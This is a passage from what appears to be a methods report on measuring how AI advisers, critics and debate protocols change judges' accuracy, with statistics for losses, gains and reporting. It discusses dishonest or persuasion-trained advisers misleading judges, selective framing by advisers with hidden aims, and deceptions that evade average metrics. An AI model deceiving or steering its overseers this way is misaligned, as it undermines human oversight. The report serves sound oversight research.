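The change in people's confidence is more worrying. It moved towards the model's answer when they read it, and moved further after they had done their own research, even when the answer was wrong. It moved less for wrong answers, so the research helped somewhat. But many people treated finding nothing against the answer as support for it. One of them, stuck on a legal question, wrote of having "no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

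Ten more people did the same research without AI and also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the model's answers, and two others scored 50% and 58%. Scores varied much less among the people with AI, as one would expect if most of them relied on the same source. With only ten people the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the model's answer may have lowered the scores of strong researchers and raised those of weak ones.

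### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues tested which parts of an AI system's help cause harm when the system is wrong. Their fact-checking assistant searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim in a sentence, gave a verdict and stated its confidence. Separate groups of people saw different combinations of these parts. The results below are for the 280 low-confidence sentences.

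When the assistant was wrong, three combinations made people significantly less accurate: the full report, the full report without the confidence score, and the verdict with only the confidence score. The verdict alone did not significantly reduce accuracy, and neither did any version without the verdict. So the harm came from showing a verdict together with reasoning or a confidence score.

Only the search results with quotations helped without doing harm. Search results without the quotations had no effect. The obvious explanation is that people who saw only evidence had no conclusion to copy and had to reach their own. Jain and colleagues also suggest that the assistant may collect sound evidence but draw the wrong conclusion from it, in which case the evidence is still useful. If so, some of the advice labelled wrong in the evidence-only condition contained sound evidence.

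The next table shows these results alongside those from the two earlier experiments. The 45% and the figures for COVID-19, Lojban, law and medicine are this report's own calculations.

| | Adviser right: alone | Adviser right: with help | Adviser wrong: alone | Adviser wrong: with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims, consultancy | 62% | 84% | 61% | 37% |
| Law, medicine and Lojban, conversation | not published | 82% | not published | 38% |
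| Fact-checking, full report without confidence | 71% | 86% | 61% | 45% |
| Fact-checking, evidence only | 71% | 79% | 61% | 64% |

The first three rows are similar even though the tasks were very different. People with an adviser who argued for an answer were right more than 80% of the time when that answer was right, and less than half the time when it was wrong. In the fact-checking study, the 16-point drop means that, among the sentences the assistant got wrong, people given the full report misjudged at least a quarter of those they would have judged correctly alone.

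Evidence alone is the safer help, but the full report can be better on average. When the assistant was right, the full report added about 15 points and evidence alone added 8. If those effects stayed the same, the full report would give higher accuracy once the assistant was right on more than about 74% of sentences (own calculation). It was right on 60.5% of these 280 sentences, but on 87.7% of the whole set of 1,918. Jain and colleagues found that some fuller reports beat evidence alone on sentences where the assistant was more confident.

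This complicates the use of filters. Jain and colleagues sent people only the sentences on which the assistant was unsure and kept its own verdict on the others, which raised accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%, or 91.3% when people also saw the evidence. Sending people the items where the AI is weakest makes good use of them, but the AI's advice is also least reliable on those items. An experimenter who measured l and g on all the items would overestimate how much the same advice would help on the ones sent to people.

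Evidence no longer made a significant difference in a later round, when people from the same pool had become more practised. Unassisted accuracy on the 280 sentences was 74%, up from 67%, and the full report with confidence lowered accuracy to 70% (p = 0.004). Part of this follows from the equation for the net change, since better judges have more right answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to correct. Practice may also have changed the gain and loss rates, and the published accuracies aren't enough to separate the two effects.

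A bonus for accuracy raised unassisted accuracy from 61% to 67% on the sentences the assistant got wrong. Even with the bonus, people who saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict were significantly less accurate on those sentences than people who worked alone.

### When the adviser is a critic

AI judges that grade solutions with a critic's help show a similar dependence on whether the critic is right. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports the judge's "recall" separately for right and wrong critics. Recall here is presumably the share of cases in which the judge reached the right verdict.

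| Critic and judge | Critic right | Critic wrong |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 90% | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 88% | 47% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 78% | 52% |

Elasky and colleagues conclude that the judge is probably just accepting whatever the critic says. That seems too strong, because a judge who always copied the critic would score 0% when the critic was wrong, and these judges scored about 50%, although random guessing would do as well. The table doesn't include the judges' verdicts on the same solutions without a critic, so we can't tell how many of the errors were losses. They also warn against comparing the rows, since a better critic makes fewer mistakes and probably makes them on harder problems.

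Swapping the judge gives better evidence of deference. Elasky and colleagues replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the stronger Qwen3.5-122B on the same programming solutions. Without a critic, the grading score rose from 66 to 80. With the critic's opening statement, it was 85 for both judges. If the judges had deferred only on solutions they couldn't grade themselves, the stronger one should have scored higher, so the equal scores look more like plain deference. However, the stronger judge was the same model as the critic, so its own judgment may have added little to the critic's.

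Deferring to these critics mostly helped, because they usually erred by approving a wrong solution and seldom invented a fault in a correct one. A judge who followed them would therefore reject more wrong solutions without rejecting many more correct ones, which explains why judges endorsed fewer wrong solutions in the pairings where debate helped. A critic trained to win arguments might instead invent faults in correct solutions, and a judge who deferred to it would then reject more correct solutions.

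One reader of the post worried that the grading score favoured debate because it penalises judges who agree with nearly everything, which judges under consultancy tend to do. Elasky and colleagues replied with results for plain accuracy, which still put debate ahead by about 11 points in both logic pairings and by 8 points for the larger Qwen pairing on programming. In new tests on mathematics, debate was ahead by 2.5 points for the larger Qwen pairing and by 5 for gpt-oss, which had shown no significant benefit on programming.

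Whether the judge endorses fewer wrong solutions depends on the baseline. With Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge, debate led to fewer wrong endorsements than consultancy did. But compared with showing the judge only the solution, adding the critic's opening statement raised the judge's acceptance of wrong solutions by 8.5 points. It raised acceptance of right solutions by far more, so accuracy improved by about 17 points overall (own calculation). The 8.5-point increase amounts to only about four of some 47 wrong solutions, so it could be noise, but if it is real, these losses are of the more damaging kind.

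## How should the split be reported?

A report of gains and losses should start with the four counts, because readers can calculate the other figures from them. Suppose a judge answers 400 questions alone and then again under a protocol.

| | Right under the protocol | Wrong under the protocol | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right alone | 204 | 36 | 240 |
| Wrong alone | 52 | 108 | 160 |
| **Total** | **256** | **144** | **400** |

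Accuracy rises from 60% to 64%. The results then fit into three lines:

- Loss rate: 36 of 240, or 15% (95% interval 11–20%)
- Gain rate: 52 of 160, or 32.5% (26–40%)
- Net change: +4.0 points (−0.6 to +8.6)

The intervals for the two rates come from Wilson's formula for a proportion, which Chandrahas (2026) includes in *evalci*, a software library for comparing language models. The formula gives a sensible interval even when there are no losses. For example, Gemini 3 Flash lost none of its 184 right answers in the debates about science and technology, a result compatible with a true loss rate of up to 2% (own calculation).

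The interval for the net change has to use the fact that the same items appear in both conditions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends taking the difference on each item and calculating the standard error from those differences. A gain scores +1, a loss −1 and an unchanged item 0, so the formula reduces to

standard error = √[(share of items that changed − net change²) / number of items]

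Here the standard error is √[(0.22 − 0.04²) / 400], or 2.3 points, and the interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side. Treating the 60% and the 64% as results from two unrelated sets of questions would give a wider interval, from −2.7 to +10.7. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) explains the difference in width by separating two sources of noise, the judge's inconsistency and the choice of questions. Pairing removes much of the second, because a question that is hard for the judge alone is usually hard under the protocol too.

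### McNemar's test

McNemar's test checks whether gains and losses are equally common. It ignores the 312 items whose result didn't change and uses only the 88 that did. If the protocol had no net effect, each of the 88 would be as likely to be a loss as a gain, so the experimenter would expect about 44 of each. The test compares the actual difference with what coin tosses would produce:

z = (52 − 36) / √88 = 1.71, which gives p = 0.088

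Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared several versions of the test in 9,595 scenarios with no real effect. The "exact" version, which textbooks often recommend for small samples, had an average false-alarm rate of 2% instead of the intended 5%, so it misses real effects too often. Fagerland et al. recommend either the version above, whose false-alarm rate sometimes went slightly over 5%, or a "mid-p" version, whose rate never did. In the example, the exact version gives p = 0.109 and the mid-p version gives p = 0.089.

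All three p-values are above 0.05, but the test only concerns the difference between gains and losses. With the protocol, the judge gave wrong answers to 36 questions it had got right alone, and the interval for that loss rate starts at 11%. An experimenter who wrote only that the protocol "had no significant effect" would omit these losses.

A second protocol has 4 losses and 20 gains on the same 400 items. Its net change is also +4.0 points, but McNemar's test gives p = 0.001 and the interval runs from +1.6 to +6.4. The first protocol's net effect is less certain because it changed more answers in both directions.

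An inconsistent judge gets some known items wrong on a second try even without the protocol, so a precise loss rate doesn't prove that the protocol caused the losses. Suppose the judge answers the 240 known items again unassisted and gets 12 wrong, 6 of which were also wrong under the protocol. Then 30 items were wrong only under the protocol and 6 only in the repeat run. McNemar's test on these 36 items gives z = 24/√36 = 4, so p is below 0.001. The protocol's loss rate is 10 percentage points higher than the repeat run's, with an interval from 5 to 15. This difference could still understate the harm, because the protocol may improve on the repeat run for items the judge first got right by luck.

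A high p-value isn't enough to show that a protocol is harmless. The experimenter should decide beforehand how large a loss would matter and check that the whole interval lies below it. With a limit of 10% on the loss rate, the protocol in the example would fail whatever its net change. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) combines limits of this kind with a null test on two samples from the same model, which works like a repeat baseline. Similarly, for the two pairings where debate didn't help, Elasky and colleagues conclude only that any benefit was smaller than about 3 to 5 points on their grading score.

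### Several answers to the same item

The calculations so far assume 400 separate questions. If the 400 rows were five runs of the judge on 80 questions, they wouldn't be independent, and the intervals would be too narrow. In the extreme case where the five runs always agreed, the data would contain only 80 independent results, and the interval for the net change would run from −6.2 to +14.2.

The usual remedy is to resample whole questions:

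1. Draw 80 questions at random from the 80, allowing repeats.
2. Take all five runs of each question drawn, and recalculate the four counts, both rates and the net change.
3. Do this several thousand times, and use the middle 95% of the results for each figure as its interval.

Elasky and colleagues did this with 10,000 resamples of their tasks. Miller considers resampling unnecessary for a simple average, but it's convenient for loss and gain rates because the number of known items also varies between resamples.

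The correction can be large. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error. The debates about science and technology used each pair of statements twice, so Gemini 3 Flash's 184 right answers may carry only about as much information as 92 independent ones. That would raise the upper limit on its loss rate from 2% to 4% (own calculation).

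Judges can be clusters too, as in the COVID-19 experiment, where each person judged several claims. Resampling only the questions doesn't account for this, so a cautious experimenter would resample people too. People who discuss an item also influence one another, so Carro and colleagues treated each discussion room as one unit. They calculated each room's net change in correct answers, then randomly reversed the signs of these changes many times to see what chance would produce.

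### How many items are enough?

The number of items needed to detect a net change depends on how many answers the protocol changes. With one run per condition, an 80% chance of detecting the effect and the usual 5% significance level, Miller's sample-size formula becomes

n ≈ 7.85 × (c − d²) / d²

where c is the share of items that change and d is the net change to detect. To detect a gain of 4 points when 22% of items change, as in the main example, an experimenter needs about 1,070 items. When only 6% change, about 290 are enough. A small pilot that estimates c can therefore prevent an inconclusive experiment.

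The precision of the loss rate depends on the number of known items, and the precision of the gain rate depends on the number of unknown ones. If the judge got 90% of the 400 questions right alone, only 40 would be unknown, and a gain rate of 32.5% would have an interval from 20% to 48%.

Running the judge more often on the same questions makes its accuracy score more precise, but only up to a point. Miller calculates, for an example where question difficulty is evenly spread, that two answers per question reduce the score's variance by a third and four reduce it by half. Further repeats can't reduce it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

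### Searching for harmful topics

An experimenter who finds a 15% loss rate will want to know which topics the losses are in, but a list of "dangerous" and "safe" topics could easily come from chance alone. Suppose the 400 items cover ten topics with 24 known items each, and the true loss rate is 15% in every topic. There is still about a 45% chance that at least one topic will show seven or more losses, a rate of 29% or higher, and about a two-in-three chance that at least one will show one loss or none.

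Holm's correction sets a stricter standard for significance when several topics are tested. With ten tests, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/10, the next below 0.05/9, and so on until one fails. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected proportion of false alarms among the topics flagged, which suits an exploratory search that a later experiment will check.

The correction for multiple comparisons has to cover every comparison the experimenter made, including those left out of the paper. Chandrahas reanalysed a published ranking of nine language models, which implies 36 pairwise comparisons. After Holm's correction for all 36, three of the eight gaps between models next to each other in the ranking were not significant, even though each model had answered about 14,000 questions.

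### What to publish

The four counts are hard to interpret without some information about how the experimenter obtained them:

- The rule for known items, fixed before anyone sees the protocol's results. In the example, requiring the judge to be right in both unassisted runs would leave 228 known items and 30 losses, so the loss rate would fall from 15% to 13%. An experimenter who picks the rule afterwards can pick the more flattering figure.
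- The unassisted prompt, the number of runs and the judge's settings. A change of prompt nearly halved the apparent benefit of one critic in Elasky and colleagues' tests. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. A judge who would get an item right 60% of the time may then get it right every time, so the flips disappear although the judge knows no more than before.
- The repeat baseline, with its own four counts.
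- The adviser's accuracy on known and unknown items separately, based on what it told the judge.
- The result for every item, so that other people can apply a different rule.

Chandrahas's data format has one row per answer, with the item, the model, the score and, optionally, the topic and run number. It would need only small additions for an oversight experiment, which should also record the condition, the judge, the answer each adviser defended and the order of the arguments. Reanalysis is much weaker without such data: Chandrahas had only the nine models' overall accuracies, so couldn't use a paired test. Carro and colleagues published their data and code, and Elasky and colleagues released the saved outputs of each round.

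The following table has room for a repeat baseline and two protocols.

| | Repeat baseline | Protocol 1 | Protocol 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of items; judges and runs per item | | | |
| Right alone, right again | | | |
| Right alone, then wrong (losses) | | | |
| Wrong alone, then right (gains) | | | |
| Wrong both times | | | |
| Loss rate: losses / known items (95% interval) | | | |
| Gain rate: gains / unknown items (95% interval) | | | |
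| Net change in points (95% interval) | | | |
| Adviser's accuracy on known items | none | | |
| Adviser's accuracy on unknown items | none | | |
| Loss rate where the adviser was wrong | none | | |
| Gain rate where the adviser was right | none | | |

The denominators are worth printing in full so that readers don't mistake a loss share for a loss rate. An experiment with separate groups can't provide the four counts, but it can provide both accuracies and the range of losses consistent with them. The last four rows don't apply to two-sided debates.

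### What does a loss cost?

Net change gives a loss and a gain equal weight, which is a value judgment that an experimenter can easily make without noticing. If one loss is as bad as w gains are good, the weighted net change is (gains − w × losses) divided by the number of items.

| Cost of one loss | Weighted net change (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Half a gain | +8.5 | +4.8 to +12.2 |
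| One gain | +4.0 | −0.6 to +8.6 |
| Two gains | −5.0 | −11.8 to +1.8 |
| Three gains | −14.0 | −23.4 to −4.6 |

If a loss counts twice as much as a gain, the estimate for the same 400 items changes from a benefit of 4 points to a harm of 5. Neither estimate is clearly different from zero, so we can't tell from these data whether the protocol helps or harms in either case. If a loss counts three times as much as a gain, the harm is clear.

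Gains and losses balance when each loss counts as much as 52/36, or 1.44, gains, with an interval from about 0.9 to 2.2. This may be the most useful single number to add to the report, because readers who think a loss is worth three gains can reject the protocol, and those who think it is worth half a gain can accept it. Giving losses a weight of w also changes the break-even accuracy to g / (g + w·l). At equal weights it is 68%, so the protocol helps a judge who starts at 60%. At a weight of two it falls to 52%, so the protocol hurts that judge.

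Equal weights are reasonable if all errors do the same damage, and a higher weight makes sense if the verdicts will serve as rewards in training. When the judge grades solutions, the report should count wrong solutions newly accepted separately from right solutions newly rejected, so readers can weight them differently.

Counting flips can also miss changes in the reward. In the 2026 training experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the judge voted eight times on each solution, and the reward was the share of votes in the solver's favour. If critiques reduced the votes for a correct solution from eight to five, the majority verdict would stay right but the reward would fall by more than a third. An experimenter who plans to use the vote share as a reward should report the average change in votes as well as the four counts.

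The experimenter should choose how to weight gains against losses before seeing the results, because almost any protocol with both can look good at some weights and bad at others.

### Is judge accuracy the right target?

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that researchers shouldn't score protocols by the judge's accuracy at all. They argue that oversight is meant to make honesty an AI system's most rewarding strategy, and that a protocol can produce accurate judges without doing that.

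Their main example is a protocol they call OpenTrust, in which the adviser chooses any answer and the judge always accepts it. On a sample of school arithmetic problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right answer more than 90% of the time, so a weak judge under OpenTrust would be very accurate. But the protocol provides no oversight, because a dishonest adviser would earn the same reward as an honest one.

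They propose measuring the agent score difference instead. The experimenter runs each question twice, once with the adviser arguing for the true answer and once with it arguing for the false one. The score is

log p(true) − log p(false)

where p(true) is the probability the judge gives the true answer after the adviser has argued for it, and p(false) is the probability the judge gives the false answer after the adviser has argued for that. If the two are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference is 0.29, and honesty pays. Under OpenTrust both are 1, so the difference is zero.

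In a small demonstration, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tested the measure on 100 arithmetic problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the only judge and a version of the score based on squared errors. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, depending on the format, and consultancy between 0.28 and 0.37. A judge that heard no arguments scored 1.24. Without arguments, the adviser is rewarded more for defending whatever the judge already believes, so honesty is the better strategy whenever the judge is right. Lying was therefore much more rewarding with a consultant than with no discussion.

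The OpenTrust example is a fair objection to the split as well as to net accuracy. If the adviser were right on 90% of both known and unknown items, OpenTrust would produce 24 losses and 144 gains on the 400 questions. Its loss rate of 10%, gain rate of 90% and net change of +30 points would look far better than the results of the protocol in the main example. The rows about the adviser show the problem, which is that the judge loses every known item on which the adviser is wrong.

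The agent score difference has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't account for what the judge knew beforehand. In the arithmetic test, most of debate's score was already there before anyone argued. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also point out that their measure is equivalent to a score of the judge's accuracy when the debaters are equally able and argue at the same time. It would therefore do little to distinguish protocols A and B, although B overturned ten times as many right answers.

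The two approaches are more similar than the argument suggests. Suppose the adviser's score is whether the judge ends up on its side. In the COVID-19 experiment, consultants won 84% of the time when they were right and 63% when they were wrong, a difference of 21 points. In debates on the same claims, the true side won 70% of the time and the false side 30%, a difference of 40 points (own calculations). If advisers are scored this way and consultants are right exactly half the time, the difference equals twice the judge's accuracy minus 100%, so both measures would rank the protocols in the same order. The rankings can differ when advisers choose their own side or when the score depends on the judge's exact probabilities.

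The agent score difference also relies on current models imitating honest and dishonest advisers when told to, which may poorly predict how a system with its own reasons to deceive would behave. Both this measure and the split are averages, so rare but disastrous deceptions would barely affect either.

Neither measure covers what else the judge picks up from the arguments. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that advisers can lead the judge to the right verdict with only true claims while still choosing which facts to reveal and how to frame them. An adviser with a hidden aim could use that freedom, and a table of right and wrong answers would not show it. This is a good reason to publish the transcripts along with the item-level data.

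Both measures also describe a protocol at one moment, but training changes what the judge sees. Kenton and colleagues tracked their judge throughout training with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how closely verdicts match the truth, using the numbers of right and wrong answers that the judge accepted and rejected. Without a critic, the coefficient fell steadily, so a test at the start would have overstated the judge's later performance. To find out whether training makes losses more common, an experimenter has to fill in the table at several points during the run.
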